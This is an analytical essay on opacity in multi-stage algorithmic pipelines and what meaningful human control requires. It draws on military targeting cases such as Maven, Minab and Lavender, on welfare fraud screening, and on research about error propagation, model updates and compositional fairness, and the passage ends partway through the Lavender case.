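# Opacity in layered algorithmic pipelines and what meaningful human control requires

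## Black-box models, layered pipelines and the people who approve the output

A layered pipeline is a chain of models, databases and rules in which each stage takes the output of earlier stages as its input. Armed forces use such chains to propose targets, banks to grade loan applications, and welfare agencies to flag claims that look fraudulent. Usually an operator receives the final output and must approve it, reject it or act on it. Some stages are black-box models, which means that people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. The operator then faces opacity, which means being unable to find out why a system gave a particular output. Governments, lawyers and philosophers who write about these systems often call for "meaningful human control", which means roughly that people must influence and understand a system enough for its actions to count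 as theirs. It is disputed whether someone who approves an output without seeing how it was produced has that kind of control, and the dispute is sharpest over military targeting.

### On the screen and behind it

The operator's interface can be very simple. The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system's computer-vision models label potential targets in live drone or satellite video, each shown in a yellow box. The user picks a box, compares the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same interface. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported after conversations with Palantir staff in May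 2026 that the software can automate every step from sensor to weapon except one human approval. In trials, a soldier gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

In an invented case, a drone films a lorry in a walled yard at ten past six in the morning, while another aircraft picks up a phone signal nearby. These sensors supply only images and signal readings, with a time and a rough position. The images go to an object detector, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by training on labelled examples. The detector draws a box round the lorry and attaches a label and a score, "missile launcher, 0.83". Unless the developers have checked such scores against outcomes, 0.83 may not mean an 83 per cent chance that the label is right. Somebody has also chosen a threshold, say 0.80, and detections that score below it go no further.

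The next step is data fusion, in which software joins readings from different sensors when they seem to concern the same thing. Here a rule links the phone to the lorry because their positions are within 150 metres of each other. A database match then compares the joined record with stored maps of military sites, watch lists, and lists of schools and hospitals that forces must not strike. The phone once called a number on a watch list, and a nine-year-old map entry marks the yard as part of a supply depot. A scoring model reduces all this to one number and a ranking step sorts the candidates, so the lorry's place depends partly on what else is in the queue that morning. A language model or a fixed template then produces a summary. The operator reads that a probable missile launcher, linked to a suspect phone, is standing in a known military compound, priority 4 of 60, and can click a button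 marked "Approve" below the text.

The summary leaves out the threshold of 0.80, the 150 metres and the nine years. A developer with the right access could quickly look up each of these, but nobody can look up why the detector produced the 0.83. So a pipeline mixes stages people could read with stages they couldn't, and a mistake at any stage reaches the next one looking like ordinary input.

Real systems have a similar structure. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and how commanders can have it generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. Civilian pipelines are similar too. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) lists a declined credit card application alongside "target identified and engaged" as possible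 outputs of automated decision systems. The table compares the targeting pipeline with one for welfare fraud, both invented.

| Stage | Targeting | Welfare fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Drone video, radar, intercepted signals | Claim forms, payroll and bank data |
| Object detector | A labelled box with a score | A flag on an unusual claim or document |
| Data fusion | One record for readings that seem to concern one object | One record for files that seem to concern one person |
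| Database match | Comparison with site maps, watch lists and no-strike lists | Comparison with tax, address and death registers |
| Scoring and ranking | A priority among candidate targets | A risk score and a place in the caseworker's queue |
| Written summary | A paragraph about the target | A paragraph about the claimant |
| Human approval | Strike or don't strike | Pay, investigate or stop payment |

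Mistakes are easier to correct in the welfare case. A claimant whose money stops will notice, can complain, and may get the file reopened, though Müller points out that the person affected often cannot learn how the system reached its result. No one can appeal an air strike afterwards, so what the operator can find out beforehand matters far more.

Developers and auditors matter as well as operators. Developers build and maintain the stages, and a single pipeline may contain the work of several firms that have had no contact with each other. Auditors examine the system from outside the chain of use. An auditor might be a military lawyer who reviews a system before it enters service, or a court-appointed expert who examines it after something has gone wrong.

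### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system, such as the lorry pipeline, makes a recommendation and leaves the formal decision to a person. Much of the public argument, though, has been about autonomous weapons. The main American policy on these is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An autonomous system is operator-supervised if it is also designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

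A weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a human operator selects the targets to engage. Its software may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator and time the shot. Formally, then, an operator who clicks "Approve" on an item in a list has selected a target, however little she knows about how the item got there.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so a pipeline that just sends a list to a headquarters would seem to be exempt from it, including its requirement that the technologies and data sources behind such weapons be transparent to the relevant personnel and open to audit. The department's general AI principles, which the directive restates, still call for "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* disputes the boundary, arguing that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself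 a weapon system and needs to be regulated as one. The argument is strong where a single tap connects the sensor to the weapon, as in Rozouvan's account, and weaker where the list passes through planners, lawyers and a pilot before a strike. The American definitions may also change. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

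Officials and journalists more often talk about humans and loops. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026), a short essay by someone who has worked in defence technology, distinguishes three senses. A person in the loop approves each engagement before it happens. A person on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and has a real ability to abort. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. Saxton's example of old and uncontroversial autonomy is Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires with no human input, because a missile skimming the sea leaves two or three seconds to react.

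These terms map only loosely onto the Pentagon's. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and uses the Altius drone to show how much depends on policy. Its maker, the arms company Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, since it can fly an entire mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts a human back in the loop with no change to the machine. American policy doesn't require this, though Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and experts keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard.

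The operator of a decision-support pipeline is in the loop by definition, but we can't infer from her position in the sequence what she can know when she approves the output.

### What can stand between a person and the answer

An operator who asks why the lorry ranks fourth may face any of three obstacles, which Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes by cause. The owner may be keeping the workings secret. The workings may be public, but the operator may lack the expertise to read them. Or she may have both access and expertise and still be unable to follow, because a model that adjusts an enormous number of variables at once does not use the steps and concepts that people reason with. Secrecy calls for disclosure, lack of expertise calls for training, and the third obstacle calls for either research or a different model. A complaint that a system is "a black box"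 is therefore not much use until someone says which obstacle is meant.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most exact definition. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. For a proof or a computation, these are roughly the elements that bear on whether to accept the result. The process is essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The age of the map entry is opaque to the operator at ten past six and clear to her at seven if she has phoned the people who keep the map, but a phone call would not make the detector's 0.83 clear to her.

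The definition's weak point is the word "relevant". Humphreys accepts that a step in a proof may matter to one mathematician and be trivial to another, and that philosophers have long argued over how much the user of a scientific instrument needs to know about its inner workings. An operator needs to know the date of the map but not the voltages in the camera. We therefore need a separate criterion for which elements belong in *R*. For targeting, the criterion is presumably whether knowing the element would have changed the operator's decision.

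Humphreys asks whether a person knows everything relevant. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel divides what there is to know into three levels. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, with the actual data and hardware. Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise and considers only the opacity that skilled people with full access still face.

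Having one of these does not guarantee the others, as Creel's examples from science show. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that the field had missed despite knowing the algorithm. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in memory, so a scientist could understand both the algorithm and the code perfectly and still not know why a particular run produced wrong numbers. Some risk scores in American courts use prior arrests to predict reoffending. Where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the data contain a bias that reading the program will not reveal.

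In the lorry pipeline, the nine-year-old map entry is a matter of run transparency. The system may have matched the yard as its designers intended, but against an outdated record. The operator lacks provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and what anyone has done to it. Provenance is mostly routine bookkeeping and gets less attention in debates about AI than neural networks do, but its absence is the kind of opacity an organisation can most easily reduce.

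Developers also retrain models because the world drifts away from the original training data, and the new version may treat an old case differently. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term update opacity for experts' inability to say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives one output for an input when an earlier version gave another. Hatherley compares this with two notions from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why the trained model turns a given input into its output. Update opacity is a form of inference opacity, but it concerns the relation between two versions. Someone could in principle explain the current output reasonably well without knowing why it differs from the earlier one.

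### A secret tree, a published network and a model that changed overnight

Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with it. Humphreys' definition favours the second usage, which also fits practice better because the operator, the developer and the auditor face different kinds of opacity. Reducing one kind can leave the other two unchanged.

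A decision tree is a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions. For example, a contractor might sell a welfare agency a confidential tree that flags a claim if the claimant has moved in the past six months and the payment goes to an account that another claimant also uses. The contractor's developers can easily understand this tree, but the caseworker and any auditor without legal powers see only the word "flagged".

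The contractor can remove this opacity by disclosing the tree, the agency can refuse to buy without disclosure, or a court can order it. None of these steps requires scientific work. Some secrecy may be justified, since people who know a fraud rule can evade it, and armies have the same worry about their enemies. That is a reason not to publish the tree, but the agency can still show it to its own caseworkers or to an auditor bound to confidentiality. Disclosure won't always be enough. As Hatherley observes, trees also become opaque when they grow too large. And a caseworker who can read every branch still needs to know what data went in. If the register wrongly lists the claimant as having moved, the caseworker can't find that error by reading the tree.

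If the developers of the lorry detector published everything, including all the weights, the detector would no longer be secret, but the operator still could not work through its calculations by hand. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has proposed a useful test, which Creel discusses, of whether a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A person could do this for the tree in under a minute. If the detector needs four billion multiplications for one image, someone doing one a second without sleep would take about 127 years.

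Even then she would only have confirmed that the answer is 0.83. Creel makes this point against Humphreys, who attributed opacity partly to the speed of computers. Even if the machine ran slowly enough for an observer to trace each neuron's response, the observer would still not see how much each neuron contributed, or why the network as a whole classified the image correctly. In Creel's terms, the observer has some structural transparency but lacks functional transparency. I find it hard to see how any amount of disclosure could close that gap.

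The developers know more than the operator about how the learning process works, which images the detector was trained on and how it performed in tests, and they can answer for those choices. But they can't say why this lorry scored 0.83 either. Müller points out that even experts may not know which pattern a machine-learning system has found. An auditor with access to the weights can at least run the detector on thousands of chosen images, such as lorries with and without tarpaulins, and learn where it fails. An operator with a queue of sixty candidates has no time for that. A fuller solution has to come from either research into explaining networks or replacing the network with a model that people can read. Hatherley leans towards replacement in high-stakes work, and reports an ongoing dispute about whether it reduces accuracy. The case for replacement looks stronger for welfare records,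 which are already organised in columns, than for drone video.

In the last case, the operator has worked with the detector for six weeks. She has learned that it mistakes rooftop water tanks for launchers at dusk, so she discounts those detections. Overnight, the developers install a retrained version, but nothing on her screen looks different. The new version identifies the water tanks correctly but misidentifies lorries under camouflage netting, which the old version handled well.

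Hatherley cites Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that the accuracy of human-machine teams dropped sharply after updates of this sort, until users relearned when to trust the system. They also proposed a compatibility score, which is the fraction of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old detector was right on 90 of 100 test images and the new one is right on 95, but all five of the new one's errors are on images the old one got right. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, while compatibility is 85 out of 90, or about 94 per cent. The other 6 per cent are images on which the operator had good reason to trust the detector.

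When an update changes a model's outputs, only the developers can do much about it. They can announce the update, describe what changed, keep the old version running for comparison, or train the new version for high compatibility with the old one, which tends to sacrifice some of the gain in accuracy. Hatherley doubts most of the proposed remedies. The operator can't learn from a note on general changes why the output for a particular lorry changed, and ordinary explanation methods describe only the current version. Human experts also change their minds, sometimes without telling anyone, but the operator can ask an analyst why her view of the yard has changed, and may get an answer.

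Updates create a more basic problem for the auditor. When an investigator arrives a month after a strike, the detector may have changed twice. Unless the developers kept the version that labelled the lorry, along with its inputs, she will be examining a different model.

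## What stacking models adds to the opacity of each

A person can understand every stage of a pipeline and still be unable to tell how far to trust its output. For example, an operator uses two ordinary databases to check whether a building is military or civilian. Beforehand, she thinks the odds are even. Both databases list the building as military, and each has correctly classified 90 per cent of military buildings and 90 per cent of civilian ones in the past.

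If the people who compiled the databases worked independently, both will list a military building as military with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both will wrongly list a civilian one as military with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance that this building is military is then 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8 per cent. But if the second database copied its entry from the first, the second listing adds no information, and the chance is still 90 per cent. The operator's screen looks the same in both cases, although the risk of error is 10 per cent with the copied entry, about eight times the 1.2 per cent with independent ones.

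She knows how each database works and how reliable it is, but she doesn't know the entries' provenance. She needs it for both together, because she cannot detect the copying from either entry alone. Even a one in ten chance that the second database copied the first nearly doubles the risk of error, to 2.3 per cent.

The lorry pipeline could easily contain a shared source. Perhaps analysts put the number's owner on the watch list only because he worked at the yard, and suspected the yard only because of the old map entry. The suspect phone and the known compound would then be one piece of evidence that the operator counts twice. The strike on Minab, in Iran, appears to be an example of lost provenance.

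Models can share a source too. Suppose the two databases are two detectors from different firms, each 90 per cent reliable and independent of the other. Both firms then rebuild their products on the same new base model, which is 95 per cent reliable. Each detector has improved, but they now make the same mistakes, so when both return "military" the chance that they are wrong rises from 1.2 per cent to 5 per cent. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, points out that combinations of models often work well because the models' errors are unrelated, and that improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors resemble those of the others.

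### What a "yes" leaves out

The detector's score of 0.83 is above the threshold of 0.80, so the next stage receives the label "missile launcher". If the pipeline passes on only the label, a score of 0.99 would have had the same effect.

Each additional cut-off discards more information. Suppose a candidate has to pass three independent tests, each with a cut-off at 0.80, and the scores are accurate probabilities that the candidate meets each test's criterion. A candidate that scores 0.99 on all three has a 97 per cent chance of meeting all the criteria, while one that scores 0.81 on all three has a 53 per cent chance, but the operator sees the same three passes for both.

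Written summaries do something similar. The summary of the lorry case keeps one hedge, "probable", for the launcher, but states the link to the phone and the nature of the compound as facts. Sculley and colleagues complain that engineers routinely reduce rich predictions to bare numbers. They argue that in a robust system, a prediction would come with information about the model that produced it and how the prediction should be used.

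Developers could pass the scores along with little effort. But to combine even well-checked scores, an operator has to know whether the errors behind them are related, and the operator with the two databases didn't know this.

### How errors add up and grow

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, each right 95 per cent of the time with independent errors, and its output is right only if all four stages are. The output will then be right 81.5 per cent of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). A vendor can therefore truthfully quote 95 per cent accuracy for every component of a system that is wrong nearly one time in five. For the whole pipeline to reach 95 per cent, each stage would need to be right about 98.7 per cent of the time.

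Independence matters less here than it did with the databases. The chain is right at least 80 per cent of the time, if the four stages never go wrong on the same case, and at most 95 per cent of the time, if all their mistakes fall on the same cases.

This arithmetic treats a stage as simply right or wrong, and assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake or makes it bigger. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) contains a bound for outputs that can be wrong by degrees. Each stage has two numbers. One, ε, is the most error that the stage adds by itself. The other, L, is the most by which it multiplies an error in its input. The error after any stage is at most what that stage adds plus L times the error it received, so for three stages the final error is at most

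ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃

Suppose each of three stages misplaces an object by up to 10 metres, and L is the most a stage can multiply the error it receives. If every L is 1, the total error is at most 30 metres. If every L is 2, it is at most 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 metres, and more than half of that comes from the first stage. The actual error may be smaller. The bound is of little use when a stage applies a cut-off, because no finite L describes a stage where a change from 0.799 to 0.801 turns a no into a yes.

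Few outsiders could work out L for a real system. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026), a paper on software agents that review biomedical literature, derives a similar bound and shows that errors only add up if no stage has an L above 1. To check this, a tester must run every stage on inputs the tester controls. Published pipelines don't allow that, because a tester can read intermediate results from logs but cannot set them.

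Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, had better access and measured how changes travel through two commercial chat pipelines and one public question-answering pipeline, all built from language models and search tools. For each link, they compared pairs of runs and divided the change in the later stage's output by the change in the earlier stage's. A ratio above 1 means the link amplifies changes, and a ratio below 1 means it absorbs them.

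In one commercial system, a change in the output of a planning model went with a change nine times as large at the step that reorders search results. The next step shrank changes to about a third of their size. In the other system, four of the six measured links absorbed changes and two amplified them slightly on average. An engineer who saw only those two averages would conclude that these links barely alter changes, but most changes shrank and a minority grew, some about sevenfold.

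Small changes also altered the route the pipelines took. When Nilayam and Nayak repeated the same inputs with the models set to be as repeatable as possible, the route still differed in 12.9 per cent of comparisons in one commercial system and 25.1 per cent in the other. In the first system, this rose to 37.5 per cent when they changed the prompt of an early stage that rewrites the user's question. Typically, a moderate rewording changed which documents the search returned. The planner's output then stayed almost identical except for one changed category, and everything after that was different. These figures measure change rather than error, in office software, and the ratios depend on how one measures the distance between two texts. But a targeting pipeline also has categories and cut-offs, and an auditor comparing two logs could easily overlook a single changed field.

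A log of errors doesn't show where they began either. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, distinguish primary errors, which come from a module's own limitations, from propagated errors, which faulty input triggers. In a simulated self-driving car, they injected errors into the camera and laser detectors at rates meant to imitate snow, rain and fog, and recorded the errors that followed when the car located objects. They then used the first 180 seconds of each run to predict the number of errors in the last 20. When the bad weather was constant, standard reliability models predicted about as accurately as a model that allowed for propagation. When it came and went, the propagation model was clearly more accurate. Pan and colleagues warn that ignoring propagation can lead people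 to underestimate the risk of system failure. They knew which errors they had injected, but a real log doesn't label errors as primary or propagated.

### Entanglement in a captioning system

Sometimes an error has no single origin. The clearest demonstration is probably still an experiment in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) on a system that captions photographs in three stages. A visual detector picks words from a vocabulary of 1,000 for what it finds in the photo and gives each a score. A language model, which has no access to the photo, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares these with the photo and picks one.

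One of the captions mentioned a blender that was not in the photo. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine how much each of the three stages contributed to the mistake. The caption also stated that there was a blender without indicating the detector's low confidence.

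To find out which stage was most worth improving, the researchers used people to simulate better ones. Paid online workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 photos. In other tasks, workers corrected the output of one stage, for example by deleting objects that weren't in the photo, striking out captions that made no sense, or choosing the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers then ran the later stages on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions. The full set of corrections cost $1,850.

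| What the workers corrected | Captions rated satisfactory |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker improved the captions more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The gain was limited because only 80.8 per cent of the photos had a satisfactory caption among the top ten. Correcting the detector's list of activities made the captions slightly worse, and correcting both objects and activities helped less than correcting objects alone. The language model sometimes produced nonsense even from a correct list, such as "A woman holding an office".

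Another photo showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, but the detector also wrongly included a computer in its list. When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead, an error that the incorrect list had prevented.

Averaged over a thousand photos, the stages seem almost separable. Correcting the detector, the language model and the reranker one at a time produced gains that add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. But an operator decides about single cases, and in a single photo a correction can backfire or the blame can be impossible to divide among the stages.

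The method also requires that people can read what passes between the stages and see the right answer, which may not be possible in a targeting pipeline. The workers could look at the photo, but an analyst correcting the lorry detector would have to know what was under the tarpaulin. Ordinary testing doesn't make up for this. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) observe in *SETA* that testing the whole system shows that it failed without showing where, while testing components in isolation misses faults that arise between them.

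### Improvements that make the system worse

The teddy bear caption got worse because nobody had adapted the language model to the corrected list. Retraining the later stages may not solve the problem, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail*. They call an improvement self-defeating when developers replace a model with a better one and retrain every model that depends on it, but at least one of those dependent models still performs worse than before.

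To explain how this can happen, they divide the error of the later model into three parts. (They measure error against the best model that anyone could possibly build for the task.)

- Upstream error is the part that remains even with the best possible later model, because the earlier model's output has lost something the task needs.
- Approximation error arises when the chosen type of later model can't represent the best solution. A model that can only separate two classes with a straight line is an example.
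- Estimation error arises when training on limited data fails to find the best model of the chosen type.

An improvement to the earlier model is self-defeating if it raises one type of error by more than it lowers the others. Suppose an image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A later model that uses those representations to identify breeds then lacks the details it needs to distinguish them, so upstream error rises. Or the earlier model's output may become more accurate but harder to separate with a straight line, which raises approximation error.

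When two models feed a third, the best version of each depends on the other. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which two models make opposite mistakes and the third learns to cancel them out. Correcting one model removes the pattern the third relied on. In another of their cases, improving one model makes it identical to the other, so the third loses the extra information the old version supplied. The two detectors on one base model had the same problem.

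Their main experiment used a vision system like one a self-driving car might have. Two cameras side by side see each point in slightly different places, and this shift, called disparity, is larger for nearer points. One model estimates the disparity, and a fixed formula converts it to distance. Separate models then use the resulting 3D points to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained one version of the disparity model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second version did better on the test, which measured disparity, with an average error of 1.21 against 1.28.

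They then retrained detectors of two common designs, P-RCNN and F-PTNET, on the output of each version. The table gives average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false alarms. The last column shows the detectors' scores with the true disparity.

| Detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
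| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. The fourth barely changed on this measure, but its score for locating pedestrians on a flat map fell from 50.49 to 48.29. The last column shows that the detectors could benefit considerably from better disparity estimates in general, though they did not benefit from this improvement.

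For cars, the cause was probably upstream error. The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres, where its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond that the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2, and most cars in the data are relatively far away. The pedestrian result is harder to explain, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved model was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose noisier points seem to have made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the improved model did help, with P-RCNN rising from 30.53 to 34.20 and F-PTNET from 44.10 to 46.14. Still, P-RCNN's 34.20 is no better than the 34.42 it had reached with the original disparity model and all the training data.

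The car losses are only about a point, on one dataset, and better components usually do help. The experiment matters for operators because the better test score didn't reveal the losses. A contractor could deliver a disparity model certified as improved, a different firm could retrain its pedestrian detector exactly as instructed, and the combined system could still miss more people. Training all the models together would avoid some of these failures, but Wu and colleagues explain that developers often can't do that because some models belong to outside suppliers, some need updating far more often than others, and some don't let the usual training signal pass through them.

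### Users the makers do not know about

The makers of a stage may not know which other stages depend on it. Sculley and colleagues call these unknown users undeclared consumers. For example, an engineer with a deadline may find a model's predictions in a shared file or log and feed them into another system without telling the people who run the model. Later changes to the model can then affect that system in ways the model's makers never considered.

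Data made for one purpose can be dangerous when used for another. Suppose an analysis unit maintains the map on which the yard is a supply depot, and uses it to estimate how much an enemy can store across the whole country. A few outdated entries hardly affect the total, so nobody hurries to correct them. Once a targeting pipeline uses the same map, a single outdated entry can get people killed. The unit has met its own standards and may not know that the pipeline exists.

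Sculley and colleagues summed up their experience as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also saw teams train a small model to correct the output of an existing one, because this was quicker than fixing the original. Other teams then added corrections to the correction. Eventually, improving any one model made the whole system worse, so the teams could no longer improve it. One remedy is to give each consumer a frozen copy of the data or model and replace it only after checking the new version. Frozen copies go out of date, though, and the operator in the lorry case has an out-of-date copy.

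A pipeline's outputs can also become its inputs. If analysts add every phone that was near an approved target to the watch list, the list is partly a product of the pipeline's own past decisions. A later match with the list then looks like independent evidence, although it may come from those same decisions.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved that an auditor can't rule out discrimination in a credit or welfare system just by testing each model separately. The paper's main definition of fairness, individual fairness, requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome.

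Dwork and Ilvento's running example is online advertising. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer's system bids to show each of them its advert with probability 0.8. A grocer's system uses shopping habits to set its bids, and bids for the first person with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. Each system is fair by the standard of its own task. But if the grocer wins whenever both bid, the job advert reaches the first person 32 per cent of the time and the second 72 per cent. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two nontrivial tasks, there are individually fair systems that become unfair when they compete in this way, whatever rule settles ties.

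They also give a numerical example about groups, which applies to welfare fraud with the outcomes reversed. An agency uses two screening models and, as a safeguard, stops a payment only if both flag the claim. Each model flags everyone in group B with probability 25 per cent. In group A, neither model ever flags half the people, and each flags the other half with probability 50 per cent. Each model therefore flags a quarter of each group, and an auditor who compares flag rates finds no difference. If the two models flag each person independently, both flag 6.25 per cent of group B but 12.5 per cent of group A, so under the safeguard people in group A are twice as likely as people in group B to lose their payments.

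It is debatable whether this result is unfair. Dwork and Ilvento point out that combining the decisions brings individuals closer together. Here the gap between the most and least suspected claimants shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25, while the gap between the groups opens up. They conclude that developers can't safely judge a system fair or unfair by testing its components separately. Components that look unfair can sometimes be combined into a fair whole. For the competing adverts, a fair solution is to pick one advertiser at random and run only its system, although this means showing fewer adverts.

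### When small stages are easier to check

One large model would be no easier to check, because a single network that turned video and radio signals directly into a priority would contain no label, map entry or distance rule for anyone to question. Nushi and colleagues could simulate repairs only because their captioning system had separate stages that passed readable words between them. Chowdhury and D'Souza tested a railway inspection system in which an object detector calls smaller specialised models. They could show that fog impaired the detector much more than the other models, which would not have been possible with a single network.

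*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports lessons from a year of running multi-model systems in a large company. Measurements of each model's speed and error rate did not reveal problems in the system as a whole, but being able to replace one model while holding the others fixed greatly sped up improvement.

Checking a stage separately is most informative when the stage has a precise specification. Traditional software modules usually have one, so programmers can change a module's internals without disturbing the rest of the system. Wu and colleagues observe that learned models rarely do, because nobody can write down exactly what they should do with every input. The bound in *Exactness at Inference* implies that if every stage does exactly what its specification requires, the chain's error is zero, however strongly the later stages would have magnified a mistake.

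When stages make errors, testing each one separately predicts how the whole pipeline will behave only if the test inputs resemble what earlier stages actually produce, later stages do not magnify errors much, and the testers know which errors are related. Nilayam and Nayak warn that curated test inputs often do not resemble what earlier stages produce.

In the lorry pipeline, the database match and the 150-metre rule come closest to the ideal. An auditor can verify in an afternoon that the software finds the right record and calculates distances correctly. The detector has no specification beyond its training examples, so its test results hold only for images like those tested. Neither the auditor's check nor the detector's tests would catch the outdated map entry.

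## Three targeting cases: Gaza, Minab and a Chinese ship

An outdated database entry, like the one in the lorry pipeline, seems to have led American forces to bomb a school in the Iranian town of Minab. That strike is one of three cases with enough reporting to examine stage by stage. The others are Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo. No government has published a full account of any of them, so almost everything outsiders know comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources.

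### Lavender and the one name in ten

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the system used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population to score each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. Commanders chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. At one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. After an officer approved a name, a separate program sent an alert when the man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him.

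Early in the war, officers checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. After that, officers said, the army let them act on the list without asking why the system had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats +972's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

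An officer in this position knows roughly how often the list is wrong, but not which names are wrong. If a tenth of 37,000 names were mistakes, 3,700 people would be listed wrongly, and their scores would not set them apart from the rest. Checking the target's sex catches only the women among them. According to +972's sources, Lavender sometimes marked men who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and these men would all pass that check.

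The 10 per cent error rate also depends on the threshold. The officers said the number of names kept changing with how broadly commanders defined a Hamas operative. Suppose one threshold produces 20,000 names, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and a lower one adds 10,000 more, of which 30 per cent are wrong. The list then has 5,000 mistakes in 30,000 names, or about 17 per cent. Unless somebody checks a new sample, the officers will still believe the error rate is 10 per cent.

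Information also went out of date between the stages. Several of the officers said that hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and that the bombs sometimes killed a family after the target had left, because nobody had checked that he was still there.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine each target independently. Later that month, the Guardian published footage of a 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He explained that machine learning had helped the unit find unknown Hamas members in 2021 by ranking people on how closely they resembled known members and setting a threshold. He also stressed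 that people made the decisions.

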